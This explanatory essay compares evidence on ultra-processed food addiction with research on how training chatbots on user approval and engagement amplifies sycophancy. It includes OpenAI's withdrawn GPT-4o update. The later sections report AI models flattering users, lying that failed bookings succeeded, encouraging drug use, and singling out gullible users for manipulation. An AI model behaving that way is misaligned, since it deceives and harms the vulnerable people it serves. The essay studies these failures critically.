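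An experiment that Ludwig describes gives this point some independent support. People ate two meals with the same calories, nutrients and sweetness, one with fast-digesting carbohydrate and the other with slow-digesting carbohydrate. Four hours after the fast-digesting meal, their blood sugar was lower, they felt hungrier, and a brain region involved in reward and craving was more active. Ludwig argues from this that the trouble with such food comes from its effects after swallowing rather than its taste. Many of the foods people binge on, such as bread and popcorn, are fairly bland.

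The most striking evidence on sensory engineering is an old interview on the American television programme *60 Minutes* with two flavour designers from Givaudan, one of the world's largest flavour companies. They said they aim for a burst of taste that fades quickly, because people eat less of something whose taste lingers. When the interviewer asked whether they were trying to create an addictive taste, one of them answered, "That's a good word." This states intent more plainly than anything in the known Kraft papers. But Givaudan is not a tobacco company, and a designer's stated goal does not establish that people become addicted to the food.

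Wide availability matters because cues provoke less craving where people can't act on them. A smoker may hardly think about cigarettes on a long flight, then want one badly in the car park. At the height of smoking, people could light up almost anywhere, and Gearhardt and colleagues argue that vending machines, microwaves and delivery apps have similarly removed limits on eating. Easier access to food probably explains a good deal of overeating, but it is poor support for the claim about craving, because people eat more of whatever is within reach, whether they crave it or not.

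The authors use "deceptive reformulation" to mean changes that make a product look safer while keeping whatever makes it addictive. Smokers who switched to filtered cigarettes often inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and so lost much of any benefit. The authors think low-fat, sugar-free and protein-enriched foods are often just as superficial. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* partly supports this view, though the change it tested was more than cosmetic because it reduced overeating. In that trial, 21 young adults ate ultra-processed food in a sealed room that measured how much energy they used. When protein supplied 30% of the calories instead of 13%, they ate 196 kcal a day less on average and burned 128 kcal more. They still took in 18% more energy than they used, compared with 32% on the ordinary version.

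Gearhardt and colleagues don't apply the argument to every ultra-processed food. They accept that almond milk and some jarred pasta sauces may carry little risk, and they rank soft drinks, sweets and fast food among the riskiest.

### What happens when researchers control the menu

The best evidence that processing affects how much people eat comes from a trial that Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health, and colleagues published in 2019. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for 28 days. They spent two weeks on ultra-processed meals and two weeks on unprocessed ones, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* explains that the two menus offered the same calories, macronutrients, fibre, sugar and sodium. They also had the same energy density (calories per gram) if drinks are counted.

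People ate about 508 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet than on an unprocessed one, according to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, not protein.

Participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people overeat ultra-processed food because it tastes better. People can come to want a food more without liking it more, so the result is compatible with craving, but also with more ordinary explanations. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points to energy density and eating rate, since people eat soft, energy-dense food quickly and take in more of it before they feel full. A later analysis by Fazzino linked intake in the trial to energy density, eating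 rate, protein and hyper-palatability. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, which cites that analysis, notes that participants could also choose how much of each part of a meal to eat, so some of the difference in intake may come from what they chose to eat on the unprocessed diet.

In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets, one of foods whose texture slows eating and one of foods that people eat quickly. Eating rate continued to affect calorie intake over two weeks. This supports the idea that speed matters, but it also means that a manufacturer could slow people down by changing the texture without making the food less processed.

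Rutigliani and colleagues doubt that the effect in Hall's trial would have lasted. During the two weeks on ultra-processed food, people's intake fell by about 25 kcal each day, and if that had continued, the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks. That extrapolation is risky because intake might have levelled off first. Still, if people craved the food more the longer they ate it, one would not expect their intake to fall.

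Later trials have been less consistent. Rutigliani and colleagues describe one from 2024 in which nine men spent a week on each diet and ate more on the ultra-processed one. In another, published in 2025, 43 men ate each diet for three weeks. Their calorie intake did not differ significantly between the diets, but they lost weight only on the minimally processed one.

Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, ran a longer trial and asked people directly about craving. They delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight or obese adults in England, who spent eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight weeks on an ultra-processed one. Both diets followed the official British guide to healthy eating. People lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed diet.

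After the minimally processed diet, participants reported weaker cravings for savoury food than after the ultra-processed diet, and found it easier to resist a particular food they had said they craved. The difference for sweet cravings fell just short of statistical significance. Rutigliani and colleagues summarise the trial as finding no effect on appetite, which is true of the hunger ratings but leaves out the craving results.

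However, participants' control over their cravings also improved on the ultra-processed diet, compared with before the trial. Ultra-processed food had supplied 67% of their calories before the trial and supplied about 91% on that diet, so they reported better control while eating a larger share of it. Perhaps the healthier selection of products made the difference, or the routine of having meals delivered. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that processing alone drives craving. The comparison between diets also has weaknesses. All 12 people who dropped out did so during or just after the minimally processed diet, and the difference in weight loss appeared only in the first diet each person followed.

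What people eat regularly may also change what they enjoy. *In defense of pleasure* describes an experiment in which healthy-weight people ate a snack every day for eight weeks. One group's snack was high in fat and sugar, and the other's had the same calories but little of either. The first group came to like a low-fat test food less, although they gained no more weight than the second. This change in liking could steer people towards richer food even if they don't crave it.

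### A milkshake in the brain scanner

Hall also took part in the most direct human test of the dopamine argument. In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a mildly radioactive tracer in the body. Their tracer attaches to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, it displaces some of the tracer and the signal weakens.

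The researchers scanned 50 adults, ranging from lean to severely obese, after an overnight fast. The participants then drank a 418 kcal vanilla milkshake, high in fat and sugar, and were scanned again half an hour after starting it. The team had preregistered the prediction that the signal would fall, but on average it did not change (p = 0.62). People's responses were also not reliably linked to their body fat.

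Stimulant drugs typically reduce this signal by 10–20%, so the result is good evidence against the popular claim that rich food floods the brain with dopamine as hard drugs do. But nicotine reduces the signal by only about 5%, and some studies have detected no effect. Since two scans of the same person can differ by about 6%, a milkshake could release as much dopamine as nicotine does without the scans detecting it. The result therefore does not show that a milkshake is less addictive than a cigarette.

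The case of nicotine also makes it harder to use dopamine as evidence for or against a food being addictive. A drug as addictive as nicotine produces very little response on this test, so a small response doesn't show that a food is harmless, and the large responses to sugar in rats don't show that sugar is addictive.

Individual responses varied widely. People whose signal fell after the milkshake rated it more pleasant and wanted more of it than people whose signal rose. At a buffet later in their stay, people with larger responses in certain brain areas tended to eat more chocolate chip cookies, but not more of anything else. These findings were exploratory, and the correlations were weak. Across the whole group, the dopamine response did not correlate with how much people enjoyed the milkshake or wanted more of it.

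Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), in *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, did detect dopamine release after a milkshake, both in healthy-weight people and in patients with severe obesity. This was a pilot study, and Darcey and colleagues suspect that the positive results from small samples arose by chance. Timing may also explain why studies disagree. A scan that starts half an hour after the first sip measures the response to food in the gut but misses the first taste, which is what flavour designers work on.

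### The dispute over "food addiction"

Doctors diagnose addiction from a person's behaviour and symptoms, not from a scan. The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, does not recognise food addiction. *Ultra-Processed Food Addiction* (LaFata, Allison and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best case for taking the idea seriously.

Researchers usually measure food addiction with the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that applies the DSM-5's 11 symptoms of drug and alcohol problems to eating. A person meets the threshold by reporting at least two symptoms, such as repeated failed attempts to cut down, along with significant distress or impairment. Two reviews, covering 281 studies in 36 countries, estimated that 14% of adults and 15% of young people meet it. The adult figure is about the same as for alcohol-use disorder.

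Researchers examined 41 characteristics that 609 adults had at the start of a year-long weight-loss programme. Symptoms of food addiction were the strongest psychosocial predictor of who would drop out and who would lose less weight.

Some people also report withdrawal when they cut down on processed food. They describe headaches and irritability that are worst after two to five days and gradually ease over the next week or two. People who give up drugs describe a similar course. However, every human study so far has relied on people's memories of earlier attempts to cut down.

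Animal experiments avoid that problem. In rats prone to obesity, processed food had an effect on a reward area of the brain similar to that of addictive drugs, even before the rats became obese. Ordinary rat chow did not have this effect.

Opponents can accept most of this and still reject the diagnosis. A questionnaire built from the symptoms of drug addiction can identify people who struggle with eating, but it can't show whether the food caused the struggle. LaFata and colleagues acknowledge that people with anorexia often score highly, probably as false positives. About half of people with binge-type eating disorders also qualify, so the scale may partly be measuring a problem that psychiatrists already recognise under another name. Brain imaging doesn't resolve this. *Food addiction* reports that rich food and drugs affect many of the same brain regions, but those regions evolved partly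 to make animals look for food, so some overlap is expected.

The main disagreement is over whether the food or the behaviour is at fault. *The battle over "food addiction"* (Lustig, 2025) describes the position of NeuroFAST, a group of European researchers who prefer the term "eating addiction". They hold that no food, ingredient or additive except caffeine has been shown to cause a drug-like addiction in humans. Beer, wine and whisky all contain the same addictive molecule, but nobody has identified an equivalent in crisps and ice cream. LaFata and colleagues agree that research has not settled whether refined carbohydrate, added fat or the two together would be responsible. In a 2021 debate with NeuroFAST's Johannes Hebebrand, Gearhardt argued that looking for a single ingredient is misguided, because processing combines several into something more rewarding than any of them alone.

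Lustig thinks that certain substances in food are addictive, and he suspects sugar most. He discloses that he belongs to a group that campaigns for official recognition of food addiction. He also explains that people feel strongly about the wording because "food addiction" implies that manufacturers are to blame, while "eating addiction" implies that the person eating is.

Other critics point out that there is no solid evidence that food causes withdrawal or tolerance (the need for ever larger doses). Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra-Processed Food Policy*, reply that a substance can be addictive without causing either. For decades, experts classed cocaine and nicotine as habit-forming rather than addictive because neither fitted a pattern based on opioids such as heroin. They changed their minds when they gave more weight to craving, loss of control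 and continued use despite harm, all of which some people report with food. The authors received funding through Vital Strategies, a health organisation whose food programme has a grant from Bloomberg Philanthropies, and Gearhardt has advised law firms on ultra-processed food.

They also object that Hall's feeding trial took a broad sample of adults and was not designed to study people with addictive eating habits. The objection applies more strongly to the milkshake study, which excluded anyone with a history of disordered eating or addiction. If about one adult in seven eats addictively, as the Yale scale suggests, an average across 20 or 50 healthy volunteers could easily miss it. Even with heroin, only a minority of those who try it become addicted, according to Robinson and Berridge's figures. LaFata and colleagues call for studies that follow people while they cut down and record their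 symptoms as they occur, which would test for withdrawal without relying on memory.

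## How can training on approval or engagement teach a chatbot to feed a craving?

Philip Morris's researchers looked for what customers wanted, and its engineers designed products around what they found. Chatbot developers can automate much of that work, because training is a search for the kinds of answer that score well. If the model already sometimes gives answers that feed a craving, and those answers score better than the rest, training will tend to make them more common.

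Most of the research measures sycophancy rather than craving. A researcher can often spot flattery by reading an answer, but a craving develops in a person over time. Experiments on sycophancy can therefore show how training on a score changes a chatbot without showing how the changed chatbot affects people.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Suppose a user writes that they quit their job this morning with nothing else lined up and feel wonderful. One answer congratulates them. The other asks how many months of rent they have saved. The raters in preference training will disagree about which is better, so the developer needs a way to turn a divided vote into scores. The usual choice is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

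P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of answers A and B. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95% of the time.

If 60% of raters prefer the validating answer, the formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer adjusts the reward model until its gaps match the raters' choices as closely as possible across many pairs of answers. If raters preferred congratulation in most pairs, the reward model may also score it higher in new conversations, including some where the same raters would have objected to it.

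### Training for the score

With no restraint, training would push the chatbot towards whatever text the reward model scores highest, including nonsense that it happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting behaviour, meaning how likely it was to give each answer before this stage of training. The quantity that training tries to maximise is:

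average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets how much the penalty counts, so a small β lets the chatbot move further. This problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

starting probability × exp(r/β)

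For a choice between two answers, training therefore multiplies the starting odds of answer A over answer B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the chatbot validated the user 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 4. With a reward gap of 0.41 and β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 58, to roughly 14 to 1, so the chatbot then validates the user about 94% of the time.

The raters divided 60 to 40, and the chatbot ends up far more one-sided than they were. How much more depends heavily on β:

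| Raters who prefer validation | Chatbot validates, β = 1 | Chatbot validates, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% |

As the top row shows, the same procedure nearly eliminates validation if most raters prefer the franker answer. A chatbot that never validated anyone before training still wouldn't afterwards, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

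The example assumes that there are only two kinds of answer and that every answer of one kind earns the same reward. It also assumes that the raters' choices fit the formula perfectly, the reward model has learned from unlimited data, training reaches the exact optimum, and no other reward, such as one for accuracy, counteracts this one. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, so the 94% figure illustrates how training can amplify a slight preference but does not predict what any particular chatbot will do.

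### When agreement scores higher

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this mathematics to derive a general test for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common form of preference training. The paper proves that training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief exactly when answers that agree have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than answers that correct it. Exponentials grow quickly, so if training optimizes for the score strongly enough, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many with low scores.

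Agreement can win most of the raters' votes and still earn a lower average reward than correction. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairings out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so good that it wins 99%. Agreement still wins 54% of all votes, but the average reward gap slightly favours correction because the gap in the tenth pairing is larger than the other nine combined.

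The three researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, which were the majority.

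*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between chatbot answers. Most often, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third, so the 60% in the worked example is plausible. But raters often had good reason to prefer agreement, because the user was right.

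The worrying exception was Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people vote between answers from two models. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, they preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from paid or recruited annotators in five countries, annotators preferred the less agreeable answer 2.3 points more often.

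Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more, because they share any misconception in the question. The difference between the two collections fits this conjecture, but the collections also differ in their questions and instructions. If the conjecture is right, ratings from a chatbot's own users are riskier to train on than ratings from people who judge strangers' conversations.

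Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", although the request had not mentioned agreement. They then trained a small model under rules for 20 such values, and under rules for their opposites. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained for the values and 36.9% when trained for their opposites. The difference was small, and the team had chosen values likely to produce it. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

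### Hearts as a reward

Meta has trained a chatbot directly on its users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. The team trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts. One version gave them no weight, one gave them a small weight, and one gave them three times that small weight.

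In a live test, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The strongest version received 28% more hearts, a rise from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han's team had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. But training on hearts made the chatbot say goodbye more often, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in one case the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

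So training a chatbot on approval and training it on engagement can have opposite effects. The result also shows that training on a signal that predicts loyalty doesn't necessarily produce loyalty. The thumbs-up clicks OpenAI used in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o may have taught that model something quite different from what hearts taught Meta's. Some users also leave ratings in bad faith. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a little malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers to everyone.

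### Training for engagement

Another Meta team did train for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team set out to increase what it calls breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much they use them, if they use them at all).

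A developer can't train on these measures directly, because a week's total of use doesn't reveal which sentence in which answer brought someone back. The team worked around this in a cycle:

- Paid annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
- Other models learned from real conversations to predict what a user would do next, such as replying within ten minutes or giving a thumbs up.
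- The team used these predictions to train a new version of the chatbot.
- The team compared the new version with the old one in a week-long A/B test of how much people used them.
- Conversations with the released version became material for the next round.

Eight versions went through such tests after the public launch in July 2024, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

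Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually large lead, but depth fell by 2.9%. Training had produced answers that the reward model overrated and that people did not find more engaging. The team responded by holding later versions to smaller leads. Developers can therefore use live tests both to choose between finished versions and to correct the reward model when its scores stop matching what users do, which makes the whole process better at raising engagement.

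Over the 15 versions, the chatbot's answers became more positive and less preachy. People may have good reasons to like both changes, and neither shows that anyone craved the characters. But a reply within ten minutes, like a return visit, could come from someone who is amused, worried or unable to stop. Outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal would tell these cases apart, but Anderson and colleagues point out that these outcomes arrive late and are hard to observe, so companies train on what they can count immediately.

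The clearest sign that people want a product is that they come back to it. But Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single answer, which limits how directly a developer can train for craving. They still list retention among the signals worth exploring.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A chatbot may treat different users differently, and an average can hide this. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this most clearly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and had it talk to simulated users, which were language models instructed to react as a particular person would. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards its highest-rated answers and away from its lowest-rated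 ones.

The conversations covered four situations. In the first, users talked about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and rewarded encouragement. In the second, they wanted to book a ticket, but the booking system failed out of their sight. In the third, they wondered whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

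Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and endorsed extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the personal-problem conversations with a mixed population. Most users had backgrounds describing them as independent and rated harmful encouragement badly, but a few, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the users were not explicitly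 labelled gullible.

Such a small group is enough because the formula for the optimum applies separately to each prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the chatbot knows about the user. If a chatbot can tell the two groups apart, it earns the most reward by having a different policy for each, since the good ratings 98% of users give it for sensible advice don't offset the reward for harmful encouragement in conversations with the other 2%.

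Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round made little difference, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

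The experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots. The researchers concede that some of the simulated users' reactions were unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and when the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Because simulated users cannot form habits, the experiment could not show whether a chatbot could learn to build up a craving over weeks.

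Han's and Nie's teams later trained chatbots on signals from real users but mostly reported averages. An overall rise in hearts or use would look much the same whether or not the chatbot behaved badly with one user in fifty.

### Memory, profiles and moods

A chatbot needs information about users to treat them differently, and many products now supply it by remembering past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how 14 models responded to such information. They wrote messages containing doubtful claims, each fitted to an invented person, and placed a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation between the profile and the message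 weakened the effect.

The way a product stores memories can also affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that simply reread the earlier chat, and traces a substantial part of the increase to the step that selects what to remember. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but not in every model. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was bad at writing the profiles.

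A user's mood can also make a chatbot less willing to criticise them. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model saw every post twice, once as a stranger's story and once as the user's own. When the story was the user's own, the models dropped between 28% and 46% of the critical judgements they had made about the stranger. Most models dropped more when they were given information about the user's recent emotional state, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. The models often avoided giving a verdict instead of openly taking the user's side.

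None of these studies shows that training on approval caused the behaviour, and a considerate friend might also hold back criticism from someone who is lonely. But the studies do show that existing models change their answers in response to the kind of cue that Williams's chatbot learned to exploit. More personal training would give models more information about each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individual users, but warns that such a model would learn which emotional appeals work best on each person.

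### Where in training does sycophancy arise?

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, a November 2026 paper, most directly challenges the argument so far that ratings and engagement are the source of the trouble. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training. Testing each stage of training requires intermediate versions of a model, which few developers publish. The researchers used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

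One of their tests challenged the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, and another counted how often it sided with a user's stated opinions. The third, called ELEPHANT, looked for excessive validation and evasiveness in personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

| Test | After pre-training | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training |
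|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference training changed the averages very little. The largest single rise after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, whose opinion test score rose 11.7 points during a last stage that uses no human preferences and instead rewards answers a computer can check.

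The team also compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it didn't, to find a pattern associated with sycophancy. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated that pattern. Example answers and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many example answers. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were all collections of example answers, and those involving personas tended to score higher than others. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the datasets caused the behaviour.

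One of the three tests may exaggerate the role of fine-tuning. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) rewrote people's comments to show more understanding of the other person's view while still telling them they were wrong. The rewritten comments scored as more sycophantic on measures drawn mostly from ELEPHANT. Some of the jump from 47% to 78% may therefore reflect a model learning to disagree politely. This criticism does not affect the opinion test, where fine-tuning also raised the average more than preference training did.

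The results count against preference training as the main cause of sycophancy, at least in these models. They also show that the worked example, with its jump from 20% to 94%, is far from typical practice. In the cases where sycophancy rose, the average rise was only 4.2 points. These results are still consistent with the mathematics, because preference training amplifies or suppresses what a model already does, and Yang's team found plenty of existing sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the training data also activated the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones did.

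Approval can also influence training through the example answers. Larger commercial models wrote many of the examples in these datasets, and those models had already been through preference training, whose influence the researchers say they could not trace. In a preliminary check, they scored a separate collection of human preferences and found that it activated the pattern less than either kind of training data did, which is some evidence that people's preferences are not the cause.

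At Meta, Nie's team had its models write several answers to a user's message, then fine-tuned them on the one that the reward model scored highest. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up also helped to select the fine-tuning examples. Researchers comparing training stages would attribute the effect of those answers to fine-tuning, even though engagement and approval had determined which ones the models saw.

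Yang and colleagues conclude that responsibility lies more with developers' decisions about training data than with users' preferences. Incentives still matter, because a developer that wants people to use its chatbot more can choose training examples with that aim. A company that uses A/B tests to choose between finished versions can also still pick the more flattering one, whichever stage of training the flattery came from.

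## Did AI companies set out to make chatbots hard to put down?

A developer that keeps choosing the version people use more can end up with a chatbot that is hard to put down, even if nobody intended that. Showing intent requires evidence of what people at the company planned, and outsiders have far less of that evidence for AI companies than for tobacco companies. They have the companies' own publications and a handful of leaked documents, which show what somebody at the company wrote, along with employees' accounts to reporters and allegations that plaintiffs still have to prove in court.

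### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, because the company published two accounts of it within about a week of the release. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

According to the longer account, the update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and new uses of customer feedback, such as the reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

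This can happen without anyone removing the check. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' clicks put the flattering one 3 points ahead. If clicks count at half weight, the frank answer still scores half a point higher overall. At full weight it scores one point lower, although the main signal has not changed.

The updated chatbot did more than pay compliments. It also fuelled users' anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

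OpenAI's routine tests looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed happy, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though, as Fortune pointed out, the company's published rules for the model already prohibited flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' favourable signals, and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said that HH, the company's name for the winning version in the A/B test, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

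The two accounts conflict on how specific the warning was, which matters for blame. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss sycophancy. The team thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. If these employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than it has admitted.

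The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

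OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It could have had such a test earlier, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch. Users got no transition period. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5.

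Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman quickly promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again.

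*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others were angry mainly because OpenAI had taken away a choice they were paying for.

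The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. They are also weak evidence of craving, because people protest when they lose a tool their business depends on, and they can grieve for a friend without having been addicted to them.

OpenAI responded in conflicting ways. In late September, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. Wu found that changes of this kind became part of the controversy. Then in October, Altman said that the company had "mitigated" the mental-health problems and that ChatGPT would again behave "more like what people liked about 4o" (Keegan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*).

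On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said feedback from the model's admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

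Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times as high. These GPT-4o users protested again, and this time OpenAI did not give in.

### Stated aims and internal goals

OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention, and a spokeswoman told the Times that it seeks "healthy engagement". Altman told reporters in August 2025 that the company would let people use ChatGPT as they wish, but not so much that those in fragile mental states "get exploited accidentally", according to Fortune (2025).

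Four employees with access to the company's messages have described more specific goals. They said that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. They said his message linked to an unpublished memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

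A company can reach a target for daily users without encouraging compulsive use, because it can attract new customers and because a person counts once whether they send one message that day or five hundred. Turley's complaint about the safer version is more revealing, because it suggests that OpenAI knew it might have to trade some popularity for safety.

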